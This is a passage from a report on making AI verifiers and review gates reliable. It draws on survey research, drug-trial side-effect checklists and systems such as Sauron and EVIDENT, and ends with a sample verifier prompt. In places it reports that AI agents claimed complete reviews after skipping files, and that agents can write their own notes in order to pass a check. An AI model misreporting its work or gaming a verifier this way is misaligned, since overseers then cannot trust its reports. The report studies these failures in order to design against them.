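More yes answers are an improvement only if those answers are true. People may think harder about each item when they have to answer it, but they may also agree with whatever they are asked.

Several results support the first explanation. In the student surveys, people who spent longer than average on a tick list marked 5.6 entries, while quicker respondents marked 3.7. With forced answers, slower and quicker respondents marked almost the same number, 5.2 and 5.0. The quicker tick-list respondents also favoured the first three entries over the last three in eight of the ten questions that tested this, as if they had stopped reading after ticking a few. The comparison of times is weaker evidence than it looks, because ticking more boxes takes longer.

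Smyth, Dillman and colleagues also tested the second explanation by adding a third answer, "neutral" or "don't know", to two questions. If undecided people had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new answer should have drawn them away from "yes". It did not on either question, and on the one about sports teams it drew people mainly from "no".

Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), in *Does "Yes or No" on the Telephone Mean the Same as "Check-All-That-Apply"?*, found that students gave nearly the same number of yes answers per question by telephone as online (5.54 and 5.50), although an interviewer's presence might be expected to make people more agreeable. Online, students again gave more yes answers when they had to answer every item than when they ticked items on a list (4.74 against 4.19).

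Neither team of survey researchers could check the answers against the facts. Pew argues that people are more likely to hide an addiction or a foreclosure than to invent one, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. This is plausible for embarrassing events but less so for flattering descriptions. In a 2017 Pew survey, 44% of people ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list, while 78% said yes when it was a separate question. Pew does not know why the gap was so large, but notes that answers about vague attitudes depend more on the question format than answers about concrete events do. A habit of saying yes could well explain part of the gap.

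The distinction matters for reviews because "yes" can mean opposite things. In Pew's experiment, a yes reported something bad, as a finding does. A rubric usually asks whether the work meets a requirement, so a yes is a pass, and a verifier that tends to agree would produce false passes. If the rubric asked whether the work violates the requirement, the same tendency would produce false alarms.

If undecided reviewers tend to answer "no", as on the sports question, they will pass the work when asked whether it violates a requirement and reject it when asked whether it meets one. Asking about violations therefore guards against agreeable reviewers but risks letting undecided ones pass faulty work. A rubric can avoid this risk by offering a separate "could not assess" answer.

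### Asking patients about side effects

Drug trials are a closer parallel to an issue-listing prompt. A doctor can ask a participant an open question, such as "How have you been feeling?", or go through a checklist of symptoms. The open question resembles "flag any issues" because the participant has to think of each problem unaided.

Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies of this choice for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. One of the sounder studies, a randomised trial by Bent and colleagues, compared two versions of the open question with a checklist in 214 men who had enlarged prostates. Men given the checklist reported more side effects, and the two open versions did equally well. Rewording an open question may therefore achieve little, at least for patients.

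In the studies that used different methods with different groups and reported comparable figures, far fewer people reported side effects when asked an open question than when given a checklist. For every 100 people who reported at least one side effect on a checklist, between 12 and 64 did so in a group of the same size that was asked an open question. The range is wide because the drugs, patients and checklists differed so much. The review also rates the methods of many of the studies as poor.

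Most of the 33 studies questioned the same people both ways. That design tends to favour whichever question comes second, because the first has already made people think about their health.

The extra reports were often minor. In *How experiences become data*, Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013) asked participants in two malaria drug trials a general question, then a checklist, and then interviewed some of them at length. At the South African site, the general question produced 23 reports of adverse events and the checklist another 20. The trial staff rated all the additional events as mild and unlikely to be due to the drug. Participants said they had left things out because they forgot them, thought them irrelevant, or feared the consequences of reporting them.

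However, people don't always mention serious effects when asked an open question. Of the ten studies in the Cochrane review that asked the same people both ways and looked at the nature of the effects, six found that open questions tended to bring out the more severe or troublesome ones. But in one of those six, the checklist accounted for 61% of the effects rated severe or very severe. In another study, 31 people did not mention an effect when asked the open question, then rated it as severe on the checklist.

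An explicit denial can be wrong too. In one study, 36% of interviewed patients whose medicine had caused sexual problems had not reported them on an earlier checklist, although the problems worried them. Some were secretly taking a lower dose because of them. A checklist gets people to consider an item, but it cannot make them recognise the problem or admit to it. In reviewer terms, it can raise coverage while the detection rate stays low.

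Checklists also take time. In a study of children's medicines, 74% of clinicians thought that a full review of the body's systems took too long, although most parents were content with its length. Only 15% of the effects it found led to clinical action, compared with 31% of those found by the open question. But it found about half of the effects that the clinicians considered relevant, so dropping it would have meant missing some of them. Makers of code review tools face a similar choice when they shorten their lists to spare developers' attention.

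### Recording an explicit zero

Even people who have considered a question may leave it blank if the answer is "none". *Nothing Matters*, a study using questions from the US Census Bureau, compared three ways of recording a zero in a web survey. About 150 people received each version and answered four questions, such as how many children lived in their household.

| Way to report zero | Answers missing | Form used wrongly |
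|---|---|---|
| Tick a separate "none" box | 2.31% | 3.86% |
| Enter "0" in the answer field | 0.44% | 0% |
| Answer a yes/no question first, then give a number | 1.29% | 0.57% |

The most common mistake with the "none" box was ticking it and also writing a number. The differences are statistically significant but small, with about 14 missing answers for the "none" box and three for the zero, out of roughly 600 each. The participants had volunteered for an online panel, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

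Still, the better designs share a useful feature, which is that every answer goes in the same place whether or not it is zero. A review form can do the same with one verdict field per requirement:

```json
{"requirement_1": "met", "requirement_2": "not met", "requirement_3": null}
```

A verdict field that starts as `null`, meaning the answer is missing, stays `null` until something fills it in, whereas a findings list is usually empty from the start.

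Requiring an answer can also produce false answers. *Nothing Matters* recounts that the online form of the 2006 Canadian census did not accept "0" for hours worked, and people had to tick a "none" box instead. Online respondents were more likely than those on paper to report exactly one hour. The researchers concluded that some people with no work had probably entered the smallest number the form would accept. Reviewer B would be in a similar position if the review form accepted only "met" and "not met" for the four requirements it could not see.

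### Whether this works for AI judges

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given an AI judge the same work twice, once asking it to list any issues and once requiring a verdict on each requirement. The benefit of requiring these verdicts from AI judges is therefore inferred from studies of people and from experiments on related questions, and those experiments have conflicting results.

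The two most encouraging results, both described earlier, come from Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact check of medical notes and Mahdavi and colleagues' step-by-step check of proofs. Both checks caught more faults, although the proof check also rejected far more sound proofs. Neither experiment isolates the effect of requiring an answer on every item, because the medical notes check also required a list drawn up from the source, and the proof check went through the steps of each proof instead of a list of requirements.

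The largest comparison of grading methods comes from the US research organisation RAND. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of having a model score written answers:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge gives a yes or no on each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
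- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program tunes their weights on artificial examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program searches for the prompt that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

They measured how far the judge's scores were from those of human experts. For $n$ answers, with judge's score $\hat{s}_i$, expert score $s_i$ and a scale of length $r$, the error is

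$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat{s}_i - s_i|}{r}.$$

The table averages the published errors over the five judge models, for the two methods that split the rubric up.

| Material | Splitting method | Error, single rubric | Error, split | Models that did worse when split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Criteria decomposition | 12.9% | 15.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Criteria decomposition | 11.9% | 25.7% | 5 of 5 |
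| Biology answers | List of items | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Records of agents ordering DNA | List of items | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5 of 5 |

Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric in all ten comparisons, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4.1 on the essays. This is good evidence against splitting up a rubric that asks for an overall impression. It is weaker evidence about required verdicts, because the method also changed the weights. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuning fitted the artificial examples too closely.

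The list of items is closer to the fix discussed here. On the biology answers, it helped the three smaller judge models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, perhaps because small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. But there were only 48 answers, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. All five judges were also older models without extended reasoning, so current models may behave differently.

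More importantly, the error measure $E$ does not count missed faults. Suppose an answer satisfies six of ten items, and the judge credits one item that is absent but overlooks one that is present. The total is still six, so $E$ is zero, even though one of the ten verdicts is a false pass. The single rubric also set out scoring criteria and required a score rather than a list of issues, so the study compared two ways of applying a rubric.

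People mark more entries when they have to answer each one, but models may mark fewer. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions with several correct options. Three models selected an average of 0.25 options too few with the standard prompt and 0.64 too few with a prompt that took them through the options one by one. The share of questions they got entirely right fell from 33.0% to 30.5%. If the options had been possible faults, the models would have missed more of them with the item-by-item prompt.

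The standard prompt already told the models to reason before answering, which may explain why going through the options didn't help. The models did far better when the prompt told them how many options were correct, getting 54.0% entirely right, but reviewers don't know how many faults there are to find.

Judging an item on its own seems to be harder for models than picking the best of several. In *AbductionBench* (2026), where models choose explanations for a set of observations, every model lost accuracy when it could select several options instead of exactly one. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9 points and the smallest model lost 28. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 84.7% to 59.5% when true-or-false questions replaced the multiple-choice ones. Giving a verdict on each requirement takes this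 kind of separate judgment, but so does an open search for faults.

Asking for more than a yes or no can shift the errors towards false rejection. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half of them correct, and asked whether each met its requirement. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. The longest prompt required these only after a "no", which made "yes" the shorter answer, but the models still tended to report faults that did not exist.

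The amount of extra computation depends on how the judge gives its verdicts. Ten verdicts in a single call add about ten short lines to the output. With a separate call for each requirement, the judge has to process the work ten times. RAND's results give little reason to use separate calls with a strong model, but separate calls may be worth testing with a small one.

### Faults nobody listed and answers nobody considered

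A complete set of verdicts covers only the items on the list. A participant in a drug trial can fill in a symptom checklist accurately and still have a symptom it omits. A code change can meet all ten requirements on a list and still delete a customer's files, if none of the ten concerns deletion. In this report's terms, the review would have complete coverage of the listed requirements but not of the work.

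Making the list longer helps up to a point. One of the side-effect questionnaires in the Cochrane review had 252 items, and most people finished it in under an hour, but few development teams would accept a form that long for every code change. Allen and colleagues suggest that open questions and checklists may complement each other. A review form could combine them by requiring a verdict on each known requirement and then asking about any other problems. This leaves a smaller version of the original problem, since an empty answer to the last question may again mean that nobody looked.

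Some items are also too broad for a verdict on them to be informative. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a language model checked engineering requirements against a list of quality criteria, including correctness and necessity. It almost always missed the faults in correctness, even though correctness was a separate item on the form. If a judge almost never detects the faults an item covers, a pass on that item barely lowers the chance that one is present. A judge may confidently answer yes to "Is the calculation correct?" when it would have found the error if asked whether the total includes tax.

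Finally, a reviewer can fill in every field without considering any of the items. Reviewer C, which saw none of the work, could return ten verdicts of "met". Having to make ten false statements, rather than leave a list empty, might deter a person, and it makes the failure easier to prove later. But a gate that only checks whether all ten fields are filled would still pass the work. The AI agents described earlier, which claimed complete reviews after skipping files, suggest this risk is realistic.

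The student surveys had the same problem. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues measured how many people treated the forced questions as tick lists, marking "yes" where it applied and ignoring "no". The average was only 2.7%, but they excluded anyone who had answered "yes" to every entry, assuming those people meant it. That assumption couldn't be checked from the answers alone, and the same is true when a gate receives ten verdicts of "met" with no evidence attached.

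## Requiring evidence before a pass

A gate can require each pass to come with evidence that a verifier could hardly produce without examining the work. For example, the verifier might have to name the line of code that satisfies the requirement, or state what the code does with a particular input. Making up ten "met" verdicts would then be much harder.

### Questions that reviewers can answer only from the work

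The idea of requiring evidence before a pass is much older than LLM judges. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how the US Naval Research Laboratory reviewed designs while redeveloping the flight software of the A-7E aircraft. In a conventional review, designers gave reviewers a mass of documents, presented the design at a large meeting and waited for comments. The paper notes that reviewers who felt intimidated or unsure of their task could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

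The laboratory instead had the designers question the reviewers, who filled in questionnaires using the design documents. One question about each function was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" Parnas and Weiss avoided asking whether such an assumption existed, because a reviewer could too easily say yes without thinking. The designers then read the answers and met the reviewers, who might have to defend what they had written.

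*Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs* (Clements, 2000), a Software Engineering Institute technical note, compares conventional and active review prompts. One conventional prompt is "Are exceptions defined for every program?" The active version is "Write down the exceptions that can occur for every program." (An exception is an error that interrupts a program's normal running.) A reviewer who has not opened the design can answer the conventional prompt but will struggle with the active one.

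Parnas and Weiss state that they found many more errors this way than a conventional review would have found, but they give no figures. They also gave each reviewer a narrower task suited to their expertise, replaced large meetings with small ones, and had the organisers make sure that every section of the document received every type of review. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement.

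The likely effect on risk can be estimated with the earlier formula. Suppose that a verifier can always supply evidence for a part it has examined, and that it manages to supply acceptable evidence for an unexamined part with probability $g$. Then

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faulty}) = c(1-d) + (1-c)g, \qquad P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound}) = c(1-f) + (1-c)g.$$

The table uses the same numbers as before, with half coverage ($c = 0.5$, $d = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$, $p = 0.2$).

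| Chance of faking the evidence, $g$ | Faulty work passed | Sound work passed | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or no evidence required) | 60% | 95% | 13.6% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 55% | 8.3% |
| 0 | 10% | 45% | 5.3% |

If nobody can fake the evidence, a pass is as reliable as one from a verifier that examines everything, even though this verifier examines only half. However, more than half of the sound work now can't pass until someone examines the rest. The detection rate $d$ stays the same in this calculation because a verifier can cite the right line and still misjudge it.

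### Checking each claim against its source

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier for AI agents that do long tasks such as updating a household budget. Sauron marks each rubric requirement as met or unmet. It can inspect both the final state of the files and data and the trace of the agent's actions and tool results.

1. A small model groups requirements that probably depend on the same evidence.
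2. An investigator model searches the state and the trace with small queries and proposes claims. Each claim includes a source location. For example, the claim that the savings goal is $20,000 points to `budget.house_fund.goal`.
3. A program retrieves the content at that location and rejects the claim if it can't.
4. If the claim is an exact value, the program compares it with the source. Otherwise, a separate model call sees only the claim and the retrieved text, and decides whether the text fully supports the claim.
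5. The investigator proposes a verdict. Sauron accepts it only if it cites at least one verified claim and the cited claims support it.

A pass needs evidence here, just as a fail does. DeepSeek's meta-verifier and OSVerify's validator, by contrast, double-check only reported errors. If the investigator runs out of time or computation, the remaining requirements count as unmet, with a note that evidence is missing. Reviewer C could not pass anything under these rules.

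Many requirements forbid something, and no single location can prove that it never happened. Sauron therefore limits each claim of absence to what it has checked. The program checks every recorded tool call to establish that an agent never used a certain tool. This does not prove that the agent avoided the forbidden behaviour, since it could have used another tool for it. Neither a search by the investigator that returns no matches nor a shortened view of a file proves absence.

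Requirements with words like "all" or "none" need evidence about the whole set, such as a statement that all 30 items were checked and all 30 passed. A separate model call checks whether the evidence covers the set, but by default it runs only in sessions with eight or more requirements.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 requirements from 100 tasks, using human annotators' verdicts as the reference. About 30% of the requirements were unmet. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside two existing verifiers.

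| Verifier | Evidence it can inspect | Wrongly marked met | Wrongly marked unmet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Autorubric | The agent's reply only | 131 | 557 | $76 |

Even 21 overstates Sauron's false passes, because 14 of those errors were false alarms on penalty items, where "met" means that the agent misbehaved.

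In another test, Sanayei and colleagues inserted faults into records of agents' work and paired each faulty record with a sound one. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the sound records. Gandalf, even with the full trace, detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%. In one type of fault, a tool reported a value that was missing from the final state. Sauron separated these records perfectly from the sound ones, while Gandalf flagged the sound ones more often, although it had access to both the tool's report and the final state.

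Checking claims accounts for only part of Sauron's advantage. When Sanayei and colleagues accepted every claim whose source existed, without testing whether the source supported it, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.93 and the cost fell by 40%. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. They did not test a version without citations, so the benefit of requiring citations is unknown.

Evidence of absence was also more expensive. On TRAIL, a set of 148 traces with known errors, the requirements took the form "the trace contains no error of this type". Sauron cost about twice as much as the alternatives, because ruling out a type of error can mean reading the whole trace. It located more of the known errors than they did, 73% in one part of the set and 43% in the other, but its "no error" verdict on such traces is still far from proof.

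### Dismissing a warning only with a proof

Software can prove that code is free of some faults. Static analysis tools search code for errors without running it, but they raise many false alarms. Dismissing a warning is a kind of pass, since it asserts that no input can trigger the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that leaves this decision to Frama-C/Eva, an analyser that tracks every value a variable might take.

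Running such a precise analysis on the whole Linux kernel is impractical, so EVIDENT has a language model write a harness, a small program that sets up the necessary data and calls the suspect code. The analyser examines the harness and the code it calls, so a badly written harness can hide a real bug.

In an example from Li and colleagues, an Android audio driver checked that a user-supplied number was no greater than 16 but did not exclude negative numbers. When the driver converted the number to a shorter format, a very large negative value could become 17, causing the driver to write past the end of an array. A language model might reasonably assume that the number lies between 0 and 16 and write that assumption into the harness. The analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, even though the driver still had the bug.

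EVIDENT accepts a clean result only if the harness passes three checks:

- **Input range:** the harness leaves each relevant number free to take any value that its data type allows.
- **Sink reachability:** the analyser reaches the operation named in the warning.
- **Path reachability:** the analysis does not skip a step on the reported route to that operation and then carry on further along it.

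The sink reachability check prevents a pass when the analyser never reached the suspect operation, or sink. In one harness, the model had given a data structure the wrong layout, so the analyser hit an invalid memory access before reaching the sink. The analysis still ended normally with no alarm at the sink, so a gate that only counted alarms there would have dismissed the warning.

When a check fails, the model gets the details and can revise the harness. EVIDENT keeps every warning it cannot rule out, including those where the analysis produced no usable result.

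Li and colleagues tested it on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. The table compares it with BugLens and Codex, which let the language model decide. All three used GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

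EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy, but it is the only method that dismissed no real bugs. About one in ten alarms that BugLens dismissed was a real bug. With three other language models, EVIDENT dismissed fewer false alarms but still no real bugs.

Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the language model chose the input values and nobody checked the harness, the system missed nine real bugs. Requiring the full range of inputs reduced the number missed to one, and adding the harness checks reduced it to zero. When the language model saw the analyser's results but made the final decision itself, it dismissed four real bugs.

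With zero misses in 40, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues had also debugged the three checks on the same 200 warnings, using harnesses from a different model, so the checks may miss mistakes that arise with new warnings. They acknowledge that the checks do not prove a harness preserves every way of triggering the bug.

The approach is slow, at about ten minutes per warning, and people still had to check 58 of the false alarms. It also works only for faults that an analyser can define exactly, such as writing past the end of an array. No comparable tool can prove that a medical note omits nothing important.

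### Structured arguments about code

A written argument in a fixed format is less rigorous than a proof but works for more kinds of question. Ugare and Chandra tested this approach at Meta and called it "semi-formal reasoning" (*Agentic Code Reasoning*, 2026). An AI agent had to decide, without running the code, whether two patches for the same bug would give the same test results. The template required it to state what each patch changes, trace every test through both patches, then draw a conclusion. If the agent concluded that the patches differed, it had to name a test that would show the difference. Like the step log in the olympiad pipeline, the template requires the verifier to write about the parts it finds sound.

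In one case, both patches shortened a year to two digits. Without the template, the agent assumed that `format()` was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the function and found that the project defined its own `format()`, which would make one patch crash.

On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections. If a false pass means calling two different patches equivalent, the published rates imply that false rejections fell from 22 to 7 out of 100, and false passes from 15 to 12 out of 70. The drop in false passes could easily be due to chance.

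Ugare and Chandra's error analysis of a second test suggests that the template doesn't always stop the agent from skipping cases or making unsupported claims, although they write that it does. The agent sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions, or guessed from its name. A template can require an entry for every test, but here nothing checked whether the entries were true.

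He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, add some of the missing checks. A program gives each entry one of four grades:

| Grade | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Open | Nothing yet |
| Filled | The model's text without a recognised source |
| Cited | A reference to a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | Something the program observed by running code |

The model cannot raise the grade of its own entries. If it writes that it has reproduced a bug, the entry is graded no higher than "cited" until the program reproduces the bug itself. The program also does not accept a patch if the record contains a failed check or a required analysis is still open.

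On a set of real software changes, this raised GLM-5's F1 for identifying bad patches from 0.256 with an ordinary agent to 0.543. It also did better than Meta's template on every measure of patch acceptance that He and colleagues report. An F1 of 0.543 is still low for a gate that works without supervision.

Another option is to check the agent's argument. The method in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates an agent's claims into formal statements and compares them with the code's actual behaviour. According to the PLDI 2026 conference programme, this caught six of the eight wrong answers in a test of 20 questions about whether two programs were equivalent. The test was very small, and the language model that translates the claims can misstate them.

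### When asking for reasons makes a verifier too strict

The main evidence against asking for reasons comes from the experiment by Jin and Chen described earlier. Their simplest prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for a short explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program after a "no". The table gives GPT-4o's errors on about 513 faulty and 513 correct programs from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises.

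| Prompt | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 | 184 |
| Verdict and explanation | 0 | about 380 |
| Explanation and correction after a "no" | close to 0 | 451 |

Asking for an explanation eliminated the false passes but doubled the false rejections, adding about ten for each false pass it prevented. If only one program in five were faulty, it would add about 41 false rejections for each false pass prevented. That might be acceptable for pacemaker software, but most development teams would soon stop reading the reviews.

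The effect of the explanation depended heavily on the model. On the same exercises, the false-rejection rate rose from 74.7% to 91.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed for Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell slightly for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and fell from 60.9% to 47.8% for Mistral Small 3.1. However, the fullest prompt produced more false rejections than the verdict-only prompt with all five models.

Jin and Chen's fullest prompt is a poor test of requiring evidence for a pass, because it asks for reasons only after a "no". They did not try asking for reasons only after a "yes", which would be a closer test. Their explanation prompt also puts the verdict first, so the explanation may only justify a decision the model has already made. Meta's template and Sauron both collect evidence before the verdict. This order may partly explain why Meta's template reduced false rejections, although Ugare and Chandra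 also used a newer model that could search the surrounding code.

Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare explanations with their verdicts and found 147 contradictions in Gemini's answers. In 88% of these, Gemini accepted the program while describing a defect in it. A gate could hold such passes for a second look, but only if the model gives an explanation with its verdict.

Nearly half of the reasons given for false rejections were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would show the failure. Jin and Chen therefore ran both the original program and the model's corrected version on tests, and overturned the rejection if the correction was unnecessary or harmful. The method does not check programs that the model accepts. With it, GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while false passes rose from zero to 0.4%. The tests included the benchmark's own, which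 a reviewer would not normally have, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is Sanayei and colleagues' comparison of Sauron and Gandalf across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. With all eight, Sauron wrongly marked fewer requirements as met than Gandalf did, and with six it also wrongly marked fewer as unmet. Requiring checked evidence therefore doesn't have to make newer models too strict, though Sauron's access to the trace also helped.

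Sauron still disagreed with the human annotators mainly because it read requirements more strictly than they did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this was the reason for 48 of 65 disagreements. For example, Sauron rejected a report that gave a billing date as "May 22" because the requirement included the year.

### Invented and irrelevant evidence

A verifier that must supply evidence can also supply bad evidence. The examples in this table come from Sanayei and colleagues.

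| Problem | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A claim that the agent emailed a report cites a source that cannot be found | Retrieving the source |
| The source contradicts the claim | The claim gives a balance of $200, but the record shows $250 | Comparing the claim with the source |
| The claim is true but too narrow | One clean sheet supports "no errors in the workbook" | Comparing the claim with the requirement |
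| The source only repeats the agent's word | A milestone labelled "LLC filed" supports the claim that someone registered a company | Finding an independent record |

Retrieving a source takes little effort and no judgement, but it catches only references to things that do not exist. He and colleagues warn that their "cited" grade has this limit. Comparing a claim with its source usually takes another model call, whose output can also be wrong. Sauron's checker receives at most 12,000 characters of a source, taken from the beginning and the end if the source is longer. It could therefore accept a claim that a long document never mentions something if the mention is in the middle.

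The "LLC filed" case is harder because the source exists and its wording supports the claim. Sauron accepted the claim, but the annotators did not. An agent can write such notes itself in order to pass, so a verifier should give more weight to records the agent cannot edit, such as a bank's reply or a log kept by the operating system. Sanayei and colleagues note that text written by an agent can still mislead Sauron, and they have not tested it against agents trained to exploit its weaknesses.

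Evidence from running the code is harder to invent, but it proves faults better than it proves their absence. When He and colleagues let their system run code, it reproduced 293 of 475 suspected crashes, compared with 253 for an ordinary agent. Reproducing a crash once proves that it is possible. The other 182 may be false alarms, or the system may not have found the right input.

### What to write when a pass cannot be proved

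A reviewer can seldom prove that a program has no security flaws or that a report omits nothing important. It can only describe its search and say that it found nothing. Accountants have standard wording for this situation. After a full audit, they state a positive opinion, such as that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. After a limited review, which consists mainly of questioning managers and analyzing the figures, they write that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. International standards call this limited assurance and require the report to describe the work done and explain that it was less extensive than a full audit.

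The negative sentence alone is no better than an empty findings list, since reviewer C could truthfully write it. The description of the work distinguishes C from A.

A review form can separate the two kinds of pass by giving a negative result its own label and requiring the scope of the search:

```json
{
  "requirement": "no passwords in the code",
  "result": "no violation found",
  "searched": "40 of 42 changed files",
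  "method": "pattern search, then a reading of every match",
  "not_searched": ["config.bin", "legacy.zip"]
}
```

The program that opens the files should fill in `searched` and `not_searched`, since AI agents often claim complete reviews after skipping files. The gate can then treat "no violation found" differently from "met". A team might accept "no violation found" for a change to a help page, but require a search of all 42 files and a second method for a change to the login system.

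## Adding a "could not assess" answer

A verifier that must support every pass with evidence needs an answer to give when it has none. "Could not assess" lets reviewer B avoid ruling on the four requirements it could not see. However, the phrase can cover several situations, and a useful form distinguishes them.

### Four reasons for a missing verdict

Suppose one requirement is that a program encrypt its backups. Any of the following reasons could leave a verifier without a verdict of "met" or "not met".

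| Answer | Situation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The program makes no backups | Confirm that it makes none |
| Not observed | The program makes backups, but the verifier has no access to them | Give it access, or ask someone who has it |
| Inconclusive | The verifier opened a backup but cannot tell whether it is encrypted or only compressed | Look for other evidence, such as the backup settings |
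| Check failed | The tool that opens the backups crashed | Fix the tool and run the check again |

Unlike the other three answers, "not applicable" settles the requirement. A verifier can claim it wrongly, as a contractor can in the defence department's scoring, so a form should ask for evidence of it just as it does for a pass. The other answers leave open whether the backups are encrypted, and each needs a different remedy. Running the review again may get past a crash, but it won't give the verifier permission to read a restricted folder.

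A verifier can still choose the wrong label. If its search for backups breaks and returns an empty list without an error message, it may report "not applicable" when the right answer is "check failed".

### How official forms record a missing answer

The model form for restaurant inspections in the United States separates "not applicable" from "not observed". Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guide 3-B Instructions for Marking the Food Establishment Inspection Report* (2022), inspectors mark each item that affects the risk of foodborne illness as IN (in compliance), OUT, N.O. (not observed) or N.A. (not applicable). For the item on touching ready-to-eat food with bare hands, an inspector can mark N.A. in a shop that sells only packaged food, and N.O. in a sandwich shop where nobody is preparing food during the visit.

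The guide also limits which items inspectors may mark N.O. and when. They may not use it for some items, such as whether the restaurant has written procedures for cleaning up vomit, presumably because inspectors can always ask to see the procedures. They may mark handwashing N.O. only in the rare case that no food workers are present. They may mark it IN only if they see employees washing their hands properly, so noticing nothing wrong isn't enough to pass that item.

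The summary loses some of this information. The form's total for risk violations counts only items marked OUT, so an N.O. and a pass both add nothing to it. A restaurant could show zero violations mainly because its kitchen was idle during the visit. A manager can also demonstrate knowledge of food safety by having no violations of priority items during the inspection. This is one of three accepted ways, and it is probably easier in an idle kitchen. To reduce the number of unobserved items, the North Carolina health department's *Instructions for Marking the Food Establishment Inspection Report* (NCDHHS, 2019) advises inspectors to vary the times of their visits so that they see processes such as cooling.

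NIST, the US standards agency, is stricter in its procedures for assessing the standard behind the defence department's 110-point score. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out these procedures, which are derived from NIST's SP 800-53A. They allow two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" can mean either that the assessor found a possible problem or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide.

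With this rule, a missing document cannot produce a pass. But an organisation can't tell from the finding alone whether it has to repair a safeguard or only send the assessor a file.

Code-scanning tools can record that a check never began. Many of them report their findings in SARIF, a format defined in OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata01* (2023). If a tool fails to start, or starts but never begins its analysis, it must omit the `results` field or set it to `null`. If it analyses the code and finds nothing, it must write an empty list, `[]`.

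A gate that uses this difference can distinguish reviewer C from reviewer A, but not B from A, because any tool that begins its analysis and finds nothing returns an empty list, however little it covers. Tools can also implement the rule incorrectly. At least one version of govulncheck, a vulnerability scanner for the Go programming language, left the field out where the standard calls for an empty list. A program that followed the standard would have treated that scan as one that never began.

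### A new prompt and output format

A form for the ten-requirement example can keep all four answers separate. The instruction to the verifier might read as follows.

```text
Check the work against each of the ten requirements.
For each requirement, fill in these fields in this order.

examined:  the files, passages or records you looked at
evidence:  the exact place that supports your verdict, or null
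verdict:   one of
    met               the evidence shows that the work satisfies it
    not_met           the evidence shows that the work violates it
    not_applicable    the evidence shows that it cannot apply here
    could_not_assess  you cannot settle it either way
reason:    only for could_not_assess, one of
    not_observed, inconclusive, check_failed
needed:    only for could_not_assess, what would settle it

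Seeing no problem is not enough for "met".
Do not choose could_not_assess because a requirement is long or
difficult. Try to get the evidence first.
After the ten requirements, list any other problems you noticed.
```

B's entry for one of the requirements it could not see might be:

```json
{
  "requirement": 7,
  "examined": ["report.md"],
  "evidence": null,
  "verdict": "could_not_assess",
  "reason": "not_observed",
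  "needed": "read access to the payment log"
}
```

The evidence comes before the verdict, as in Sauron and Meta's template. For requirements that forbid something, the form can also offer the "no violation found" label described earlier, along with a statement of what was searched.

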